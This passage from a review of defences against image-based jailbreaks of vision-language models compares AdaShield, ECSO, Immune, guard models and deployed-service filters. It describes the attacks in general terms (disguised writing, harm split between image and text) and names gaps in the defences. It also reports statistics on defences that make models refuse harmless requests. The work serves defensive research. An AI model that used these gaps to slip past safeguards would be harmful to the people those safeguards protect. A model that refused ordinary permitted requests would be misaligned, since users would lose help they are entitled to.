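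The wording of the instruction matters too. Ghosal and colleagues also tested a fixed safety prompt that FigStep proposed. That prompt cut LLaVA-1.5's rate only from 53.9% to 45.5%, while AdaShield cut it to 4.8% on the same benchmark.

### Replacing the image with a caption

If a model learned to refuse from text, it may refuse a harmful request once the image is described in words. ECSO, short for "Eyes Closed, Safety On", is a defence from 2024 by Gou and colleagues that relies on this:

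1. The model answers the request with the image, as usual.
2. The same model checks its own answer for harm.
3. If it judges the answer harmful, it writes a caption for the image, taking the request into account.
4. It then answers the request again using the caption instead of the image.

Answers that pass the check don't change, so ordinary questions about images should lose little detail.

In Liu, Shang and colleagues' experiments on VLSafe, replacing the image with a caption prevented most of LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe responses, which is good evidence for the idea in older models. But the danger is usually explicit in the text of VLSafe's requests, so the model could refuse without learning anything from the caption.

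Hu and colleagues tested captions on their benchmark, VLSBench, in which the text sounds harmless and only the image shows the danger. The table shows the share of safe answers to 200 cases, counting both refusals and answers with a suitable warning as safe.

| Model | Question and image | Question and caption | Question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 16.0% | 22.5% | 29.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 17.0% | 11.5% | 12.5% |

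Hu and colleagues conclude that captions improve safety overall, but InternVL2.5 did worse with them. Qwen2-VL answered safely most often when it had neither the image nor a caption. It then had no information from which to recognise a danger, so it may have refused because the question referred to a missing image.

Captions helped two text-only language models more clearly. Adding a caption to the question raised the share of safe answers from 13.5% to 22.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 20.5% to 33.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. A caption can therefore convey some of the danger, but both models still answered most of the questions unsafely.

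These tests cover only the caption, but *OmniSafeBench-MM* tested all of ECSO on GPT-4o. ECSO roughly halved the attack success rate for disguised writing, from 56.6% to 27.5%, but barely changed the rate for plain instructions written in an image, which fell from 9.7% to 8.3%. The self-check may explain the smaller drop, because the model never reaches the caption step if it judges its harmful answer to be safe.

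### Steering the answer as the model writes it

Ghosal and colleagues' method, Immune, changes how the model chooses each token of its answer. It makes a token more likely if choosing it should lead to a safer answer:

$$p_{\text{Immune}}(z \mid s) = \frac{p(z \mid s)}{Z}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,z)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the image, the request and the answer so far, $z$ is a possible next token, and $p(z \mid s)$ is the model's usual probability for that token. $Q(s,z)$ is the expected safety score of the finished answer if it continues with $z$, $\alpha$ controls the strength of the defence, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is the solution to a trade-off between a higher expected safety score and staying close to the model's usual probabilities.

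At each step, Immune takes ten candidate tokens from the model, estimates $Q$ for each using a separate reward model, and samples one according to the new probabilities.

Suppose there are only two candidates. One would begin a harmful answer and has a probability of 80% and an expected score of −1. The other would begin a refusal and has a probability of 20% and an expected score of 2. With $\alpha = 1$, the weights are 0.8 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.29 and 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48, so the chance of a refusal rises from 20% to about 83%. With $\alpha = 3$, it rises only to about 40%.

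Ghosal and colleagues tested Immune with $\alpha = 1$ on six of MM-SafetyBench's plainly harmful scenarios, with GPT-4 as the judge. The first three numeric columns of the table show attack success rates for all three types of image combined (scene, written phrase and both). The last three show rates for scenes alone, calculated from the paper's results with each scenario weighted equally.

| Model | All images, no defence | AdaShield | Immune | Scenes, no defence | AdaShield | Immune |
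|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.9% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 2.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 47.9% | 24.4% | 3.9% | 21.6% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 23.0% | 20.1% | 11.0% | 9.5% | 15.9% | 8.7% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 24.0% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 14.4% | 17.5% | 13.4% |

Immune had the lowest rate in every row. In the two LLaVA models, it reduced harmful answers to requests with wordless scenes by about 90%. In MiniGPT-4, neither defence clearly helped with scenes, and the rates were slightly higher with AdaShield than without it. These changes are small, and some may be due to chance.

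One possible reason for the difference is that Immune can only choose among the model's ten candidate tokens. If none of them leads towards a refusal, changing their probabilities can't produce one.

The reward model may be another weakness. It is based on Llama 3.1 8B, which takes only text, so it presumably scores the request and answer without the image. The main model still receives the image, but the reward model could give a high score to an answer that is harmful only because of what the image shows. MM-SafetyBench is a poor test of this because its harmful answers usually sound harmful without the image. A benchmark like SIUO, where the image and text are each harmless alone, would be a better test.

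Immune also increased average response time from 3.5 to 5.0 seconds for LLaVA-1.5 and from 1.9 to 4.6 seconds for Qwen-VL. AdaShield added about a tenth of a second for each model.

### Guard models that read both inputs

A guard model is separate from the model that answers. It checks the image and the request and determines whether to let them through. Some guards also check the answer, and others, such as MLLM-Protector, check only the answer. Developers can add a guard to a commercial model without access to its weights.

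*OmniSafeBench-MM* compared several guards on GPT-4o in 2025. Meta's Llama Guard 4 classifies combinations of text and images. GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The table shows attack success rates with these two guards, and with MLLM-Protector, AdaShield's fixed prompt and ECSO.

| Image | No defence | AdaShield-S | ECSO | Llama Guard 4 | GuardReasoner-VL | MLLM-Protector |
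|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite of many panels | 23.0% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 21.6% | 19.1% | 14.9% |
| Instruction written in the image | 9.7% | 1.3% | 8.3% | 9.4% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| Disguised writing | 56.6% | 37.9% | 27.5% | 55.7% | 55.6% | 0.3% |
| Harmful meaning divided between image and text | 12.9% | 1.4% | 5.7% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL worked best when the harmful meaning was divided between the image and the text, as expected of guards that combine the two inputs. In this case, Llama Guard 4 removed about 90% of the harmful answers and GuardReasoner-VL removed 77%. But UniGuard's purification worked nearly as well as GuardReasoner-VL, so recognising the combined meaning may not have been necessary.

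The same two guards did little against the other three kinds of image. Writing out its reasoning gave GuardReasoner-VL no consistent advantage over Llama Guard 4. It did better with composites but worse with divided meaning.

MLLM-Protector almost eliminated harmful answers to disguised writing, probably because an answer can be plainly harmful even when the request is hard to decipher. Checking answers was less effective with Llama Guard 3, which left the rate of harmful answers at 19.9%, and with ShieldLM, which left it at 56.3%.

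As with the image-only filters, these results don't show how well the guards handle an ordinary scene that matches a typed request, or how often they cause harmless requests to be refused.

Hu and colleagues ran an earlier guard, Llama Guard 3 Vision, on four collections of harmful requests paired with images. It flagged 91.4% of the pairs in VLSafe, 65.4% in part of JailBreakV, 54.8% in SafeBench and 30.9% in the collection with images from HarmBench. Some of these requests may be only mildly harmful, but a guard that flags 31% of a collection clearly leaves many harmful requests for the model itself to refuse.

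Guards can also block acceptable answers. Tan and colleagues tested three automated safety judges, which do much the same job as a guard that checks answers, by comparing their majority vote with human labels. On sensitive but harmless subjects, the vote wrongly flagged 23.4% of harmless answers and missed 42.2% of harmful ones.

### When the text gives away the danger

A defence can score well on a benchmark without combining the image with the request, because the text alone may reveal the danger. Hu and colleagues call this visual safety information leakage, and argue that it makes text-only defences look as good as those that judge image and text together.

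Llama Guard 3 Vision hardly ever needed the image to flag an image-request pair in the four collections, which has been cited as part of the evidence that the images matter little. A guard that is bad at combining images and text would give the same result even if the images mattered, but GPT-4o's similar result makes that explanation less likely.

Their training experiments provide stronger evidence. They trained the same models to refuse harmful requests, using either text alone or VLGuard's images and text. They then tested the models on SafeBench, where the text often repeats the danger shown in the image, and on VLSBench. The table shows the share of safe answers.

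| Model | Test | Before | Text-only training | Training with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SafeBench | 50.6% | 96.4% | 99.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLSBench | 6.6% | 14.0% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | SafeBench | 64.6% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | VLSBench | 8.7% | 14.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | SafeBench | 87.2% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | VLSBench | 13.8% | 67.4% | 78.4% |

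Text-only training and training with images differ by less than three points on SafeBench, but training with images does better by 7 to 13 points on VLSBench. The choice of benchmark can therefore hide a real advantage of training with images. Text-only training still gave Qwen2-VL more than 80% of the improvement it got from training with images, so refusals learned from text can help a more capable model even when the danger is in the image.

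Leakage may also explain the conflict with Zong and colleagues' finding that text-only training barely reduced harmful answers on FigStep. FigStep puts the harmful instruction in the image, while Hu and colleagues show a SafeBench example that repeats it in the text. But leakage can't explain why text-only training also failed on VLGuard's typed requests.

To build VLSBench, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful questions so that they no longer revealed the danger. They paired the rewritten questions with generated or existing images and removed pairs that didn't match or weren't harmful. This left 2,241 pairs in six categories, including violence, illegal activity and self-harm. Two common explicit-content detectors flagged none of the images.

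GPT-4o gave safe answers to 21.4% of the pairs and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 49.8%. On 500 of the pairs, a safety instruction helped LLaVA-1.5-7B more than any training method Hu and colleagues tried, raising its share of safe answers from 6.6% to 44.5%. The best training method reached 35.5% on the full set.

VLSBench consists of unsafe image-question pairs, so a model could score 100% by adding a warning to every answer. Repeating each question with a similar but harmless image would show whether the model was responding to the danger.

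Leakage matters less if the aim is to stop harmful requests that are fully stated in the text. If a model refuses a typed request but answers it when someone adds a relevant picture, a defence could catch the request by checking the text alone. VLSBench shows that this isn't enough in general, because some requests are harmful only in combination with the image.

### Refusals of harmless requests

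The evidence on whether safety instructions make models less useful is mixed. The *AdaShield* paper reports that the defence made models safer without reducing their performance on standard harmless tasks. Ghosal and colleagues found that AdaShield lowered the average score on MM-Vet's everyday visual tasks from 34.1 to 27.3, while Immune lowered it only to 33.8. They also cite Weng and colleagues' observation that a safety prompt can make a model give generic refusals to harmless requests.

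MM-Vet isn't designed to measure over-refusal, because its questions don't sound dangerous. Immune's small loss on MM-Vet therefore doesn't show how Immune would respond to a chemistry teacher's question about a hazardous substance.

Tan and colleagues tested this more directly with ComicJailbreak, which has harmless goals on the same sensitive subjects as its harmful ones. They tried three defences on recent models:

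- AdaShield;
- Attack-as-Defense, which puts attack techniques to defensive use;
- self-reflection, which asks the model whether its answer was harmful and tells it to write a safer one.

AdaShield and Attack-as-Defense reduced harmful answers in most models. For the two largest Qwen3-VL models, the share of harmful goals for which at least one comic worked fell by more than 80% from its starting level. The Gemini models remained substantially vulnerable, especially Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

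The share of harmless goals with at least one refusal rose by more than 80 percentage points in several models, including Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and Qwen3-VL 8B. Without a defence, the shares for these three models were 0%, 13% and 2% respectively.

That measure is inflated, like the ensemble attack success rate, because a goal counts as refused if the model refuses any one of its comics. If a model refused 28% of harmless comics at random, about 81% of goals with five comics would have at least one refusal. Even a 28% refusal rate on harmless requests would make a model frustrating to use on sensitive subjects.

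Self-reflection caused few extra refusals and sometimes led to fewer refusals, but it reduced harmful answers only modestly. It worked best on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 4 Maverick. The modest reduction is discouraging for ECSO, which also depends on a model recognising that its own answer is harmful. But ECSO's second answer doesn't use the image, so the two defences could still perform differently.

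These defences seem to trade off stopping harmful answers against accepting harmless requests. A better defence would improve one without making the other much worse, and a trial can show this only if it reports both for the same model. Many of the largest reductions in harmful answers come from trials that report only harmful answers, or that test usefulness with questions even a cautious model would answer.

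### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of these trials use fixed sets of attacks, many of them designed before the defence existed. In practice, a person who gets a refusal can change the image or the wording and try again. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested Immune only on fixed datasets and not against attackers who know about it.

They do give a mathematical bound on how much safety an attacker can take away:

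$$\text{gap} \le R_{\max}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_{\text{adv}})} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_* \,\|\, \rho_{\text{safe}})$$

The gap is the difference in expected safety score between ideal answers to ordinary prompts and Immune's answers to the attacker's prompts. $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, and KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first term compares ordinary prompts, $p_0$, with the attacker's, $p_{\text{adv}}$, and the second compares ideal answers, $\rho_*$, with the undefended model's answers, $\rho_{\text{safe}}$.

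The bound is useful only if both differences are small. An attacker can make the first difference larger by using unusual prompts, and the second is already large if the model readily gives harmful answers. The bound also applies to the reward model's score, not to actual harm. Ghosal and colleagues note that someone could attack the reward model, for example by finding harmful answers that it scores as safe.

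A more obvious weakness of the adaptive version of AdaShield is that it can omit the safety prompt when an input doesn't resemble the attacks in its pool, so a harmful request with an ordinary photograph might receive no protection. Using the prompt every time would fix this but bring back the refusals that the threshold is meant to prevent.

A fair test would let attackers see how the defence works and revise their inputs after each refusal, up to a fixed number of attempts. It would also include harmless requests that people rephrased after a refusal, because a defence that treats every second attempt as an attack would block those too.

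## Tests of deployed systems

Most of the studies described so far either ran a model's weights directly or sent requests to a commercial model and treated any response as the model's own. Services such as ChatGPT and Claude add hidden instructions, filters and account rules to the model. Several OpenAI models have scored above 90% on the company's tests of harmful requests with images, but those scores don't show whether a relevant image weakens refusals. In one experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, blocked requests made the effect of relevance impossible to measure.

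### What a service adds to a model

The simplest addition is a system prompt, instructions that the developer puts before every conversation. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did without a system prompt through the API, the interface for programmers. A study that uses the API without a system prompt may therefore find more harmful answers than people would get on the website.

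Filters can act before or after the model. For image generation in ChatGPT, OpenAI uses a separate safety model that checks all the text and images going into the generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI may use a different arrangement when the output is text.

With filters on both sides of the model, the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer is

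$$R_{\text{service}} = (1 - b_{\text{in}}) \times r \times (1 - b_{\text{out}})$$

Here $b_{\text{in}}$ is the share of requests that the input filter blocks, $r$ is the share of the remaining requests that the model answers harmfully, and $b_{\text{out}}$ is the share of those answers that the output filter blocks. Suppose people send 100 harmful requests. The input filter blocks 40, the model gives harmful answers to 30 of the other 60, and the output filter blocks 10 of those answers. The service's attack success rate is 20%, although the model gives harmful answers to half of the requests that reach it.

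The result can also depend on who is asking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained Astra to be able to apply more cautious refusals to users flagged as potentially high-risk, and OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it believes are under 18. OpenAI can also move an account to a more restrictive configuration or suspend it. Vetted researchers in biology and cybersecurity can get help that other users can't. Two people could therefore send the same photograph and question and get different answers. A researcher who sends hundreds of harmful requests from one account might trigger stricter treatment partway through the test, which would make the later images look safer than the earlier ones.

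Unlike downloaded weights, services also change over time. OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" may refer to different systems in different documents.

### Blocked requests in the Claude experiment

Puzzlingly, Claude Sonnet 4.5's attack success rate in the reassignment test was slightly higher when the scenes didn't match the request. Chen and colleagues checked how many requests the model had answered at all. Some had returned empty content or HTTP 400, a general error code for a request that a server won't process. The researchers' software had recorded each of these as "I'm sorry.", which looks just like a short refusal.

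The table shows results for 313 requests per condition. All the images contain the same kind of text related to the request, and only the surrounding pictures differ.

| Surrounding pictures | Requests intercepted | Success rate, all requests | Success rate, requests not intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 313 (100%) | 0% | none left |
| Unrelated photographs | 13 (4.2%) | 31.6% | 33.0% |
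| Relevant scenes | 130 (41.5%) | 22.0% | 37.7% |
| Reassigned scenes | 3 (1.0%) | 25.9% | 26.1% |

With random noise, Claude appeared to refuse every time, but there was no evidence that it had refused even once.

Of the 313 requests paired with relevant scenes, 130 were intercepted, Claude refused 74, and it gave some other response to 109. Relevant scenes had a lower rate of harmful answers than unrelated photographs or reassigned scenes when all requests are counted, but the highest rate when intercepted requests are excluded. With that exclusion, the gap between relevant and reassigned scenes is 11.6 points, almost the same as the effect in Qwen3-VL-8B.

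These results do not establish that Claude has the same weakness as Qwen. The intercepted requests may have been the most blatant ones, which Claude would have refused anyway. In that case, removing them would inflate the rate for relevant scenes. Chen and colleagues consider both versions of the rate biased and draw no conclusion about relevance from either.

Claude's own success rate with relevant scenes could be anywhere from 22.0%, if it would have refused every intercepted request, to 63.6%, if it would have answered them all harmfully. The same calculation for reassigned scenes gives 25.9% to 26.8%. Relevance could therefore have lowered Claude's rate by up to 4.8 percentage points or raised it by up to 37.7, even before allowing for chance.

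Chen and colleagues say they can't tell from their logs why the provider intercepted these requests. A filter for harmful scenes is a poor explanation, because all the images with random noise failed. The relevant and reassigned conditions also used the same scenes and requests in different pairings, so a consistent filter that examined only the scenes would have stopped equal numbers in the two conditions, not 130 and 3. Something may have reacted to the combination of scene and writing, or the service may have changed between the two runs. Some of the failures may also have been technical errors unrelated to safety.

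The audit covers only these four conditions. Attacks with several other types of image succeeded against Claude at most 2% of the time, and Chen and colleagues don't know how much of that was due to interception. The cause was also unclear for GPT-4o, where attacks with one type of image succeeded 62% of the time for sexual content and 81% overall. Chen and colleagues suggest that an extra filter for sexual content might explain the difference, but training the model more heavily to refuse such content could produce the same pattern.

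A better experiment would send the relevant and reassigned versions in random order over the same period, so that an update or a change to the account would affect both about equally. It would also save the provider's original response instead of replacing it with an apology. Even then, an empty response might not show which part of the service had stopped the request. OpenAI gave more information to four private red-teaming organizations that tested Astra's safeguards, including which stages had blocked a request. With that information, researchers could measure an image's effect on the model separately from its effect on the filters.

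### OpenAI's scores for harmful requests with images

OpenAI tests its models on a set of disallowed requests that combine text and images, first introduced with ChatGPT Agent. Astra is scored on safe completion, the share of its responses that a classifier counts as safe. OpenAI reports that Astra generally scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it scored lower on hate but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, performed about as well as their predecessors overall and significantly better on erotic content.

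A lack of statistical significance is only mildly reassuring here. In a category with 200 test cases, for example, a fall in safe responses from 97% to 95% wouldn't be significant, even though unsafe responses would have risen from 3% to 5%.

*Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page on Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists scores for four earlier OpenAI models. A higher percentage means a safer result. The scores are second-hand, but they give an idea of the usual range.

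| Category | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 main | GPT-5 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.9% | 93.5% | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| Extremism | 96.4% | 96.2% | 99.1% | 98.0% |
| Illicit content | 94.6% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| Attack planning | 95.6% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 98.0% | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Erotic content | 99.5% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

The two GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4o in four of the six categories. The largest improvement was in attack planning, where GPT-4o gave unsafe responses to 4.4% of requests and the GPT-5 models to none. On hate, however, the thinking version of GPT-5 gave unsafe responses almost three times as often as GPT-4o (3.2% compared with 1.1%). Most of the safe-response rates are so close to 100% that this test can show little further progress.

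GPT-5's high scores are consistent with its 2% attack success rate in MMJailBench. GPT-4o's scores are less consistent with other results. It averaged 97% in OpenAI's tests, but answered safely in only 51% of the cases that Wang and colleagues wrote for SIUO and 21% of the pairs in VLSBench. The tests used different judges and perhaps different versions of GPT-4o, but the choice of requests probably explains much of the gap. The text in SIUO and VLSBench sounds harmless, whereas most of OpenAI's requests may state the harmful aim in words.

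OpenAI describes the requests only in general terms, so outsiders can't check this. It also gives no scores for the same requests with an unrelated image or no image, so readers can't tell what the image contributes.

As in MM-SafetyBench, a high score could also come from a model misreading the pictures or refusing too often. OpenAI measures refusals of harmless requests in a separate test and says Astra improved on earlier models there. It also cautions that some of Luna's higher scores against jailbreaks may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

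It's also unclear how closely these scores match what users see. OpenAI runs its main safety benchmarks on the model without the filters around it, to check that the model is safe by itself. If it tests images the same way, the full service should produce fewer harmful answers than the tested model. But a fixed test leaves out users who try again after a refusal.

The choice of test cases can greatly affect a developer's comparisons. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, on high-risk biology, Astra resisted 97.3% of the attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol only 5.8%. OpenAI says it built the set from attacks designed to work on its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. To check that Astra hadn't simply learned to recognise the attacks in its training, OpenAI took half of them from an attacker model that it hadn't used to generate training data. The improvement may well be real, but we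 can infer almost nothing from the 5.8% figure about how GPT-5.6 Sol treats ordinary users.

OpenAI bases some of its other safety tests on difficult conversations from real use, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. None of these figures measures how often people send harmful requests with matching photographs, or how often those requests succeed.

### Tests by outside organizations

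MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, offers a more independent approach. In Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, it introduced a draft benchmark that tests models with text alone and with text plus an image. The image part builds on MSTS, the set of unsafe combinations of image and text. Each model receives the original prompts and then versions altered with known jailbreak techniques, and the difference is its resilience gap:

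$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe rate}_{\text{original}} - \text{safe rate}_{\text{jailbreak}}$$

A model can have a small gap and still be unsafe. If one model's safe rate falls from 40% to 35% and another's falls from 95% to 80%, the first has the smaller gap, at five points versus 15, but is much less safe in both conditions. The original MSTS prompts already combine a request with an image that makes it dangerous, so any unsafe responses caused by that combination lower the starting rate and don't appear in the gap.

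MLCommons reports that none of the 39 models it tested did as well under attack as in the ordinary safety test. This result doesn't separate text from images, and Goel and colleagues say that the image part covers fewer types of harm, attacks and models than the text part. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* puts the whole AILuminate family at 59,624 test prompts and 477 test images. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes evaluation with text and images as something the consortium is still researching.

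The draft benchmark also leaves out the services that most people use. Goel and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, and they reported the results anonymously, as MLCommons requires for benchmarks in development. The results can't show how ChatGPT or Claude would perform with their filters in place.

The four private organizations tested Astra with its safeguards switched on, using human experts and automated methods. OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreak that met its criteria. A jailbreak had to get past the company's policies and leave the model able to do the task well, so a harmful but incompetent answer might not have counted. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company says it has since added protections against them. This testing focused on cybersecurity and biology, and OpenAI doesn't give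 separate results for requests with images.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, ran a test that comes closer to what people experience, because it included Astra's safeguards and measured how often Astra allowed harmful requests and refused harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. The same design could work for images if each harmful request were tested once with a matching picture and once with a picture made for another request, and the harmless requests used the same pictures.
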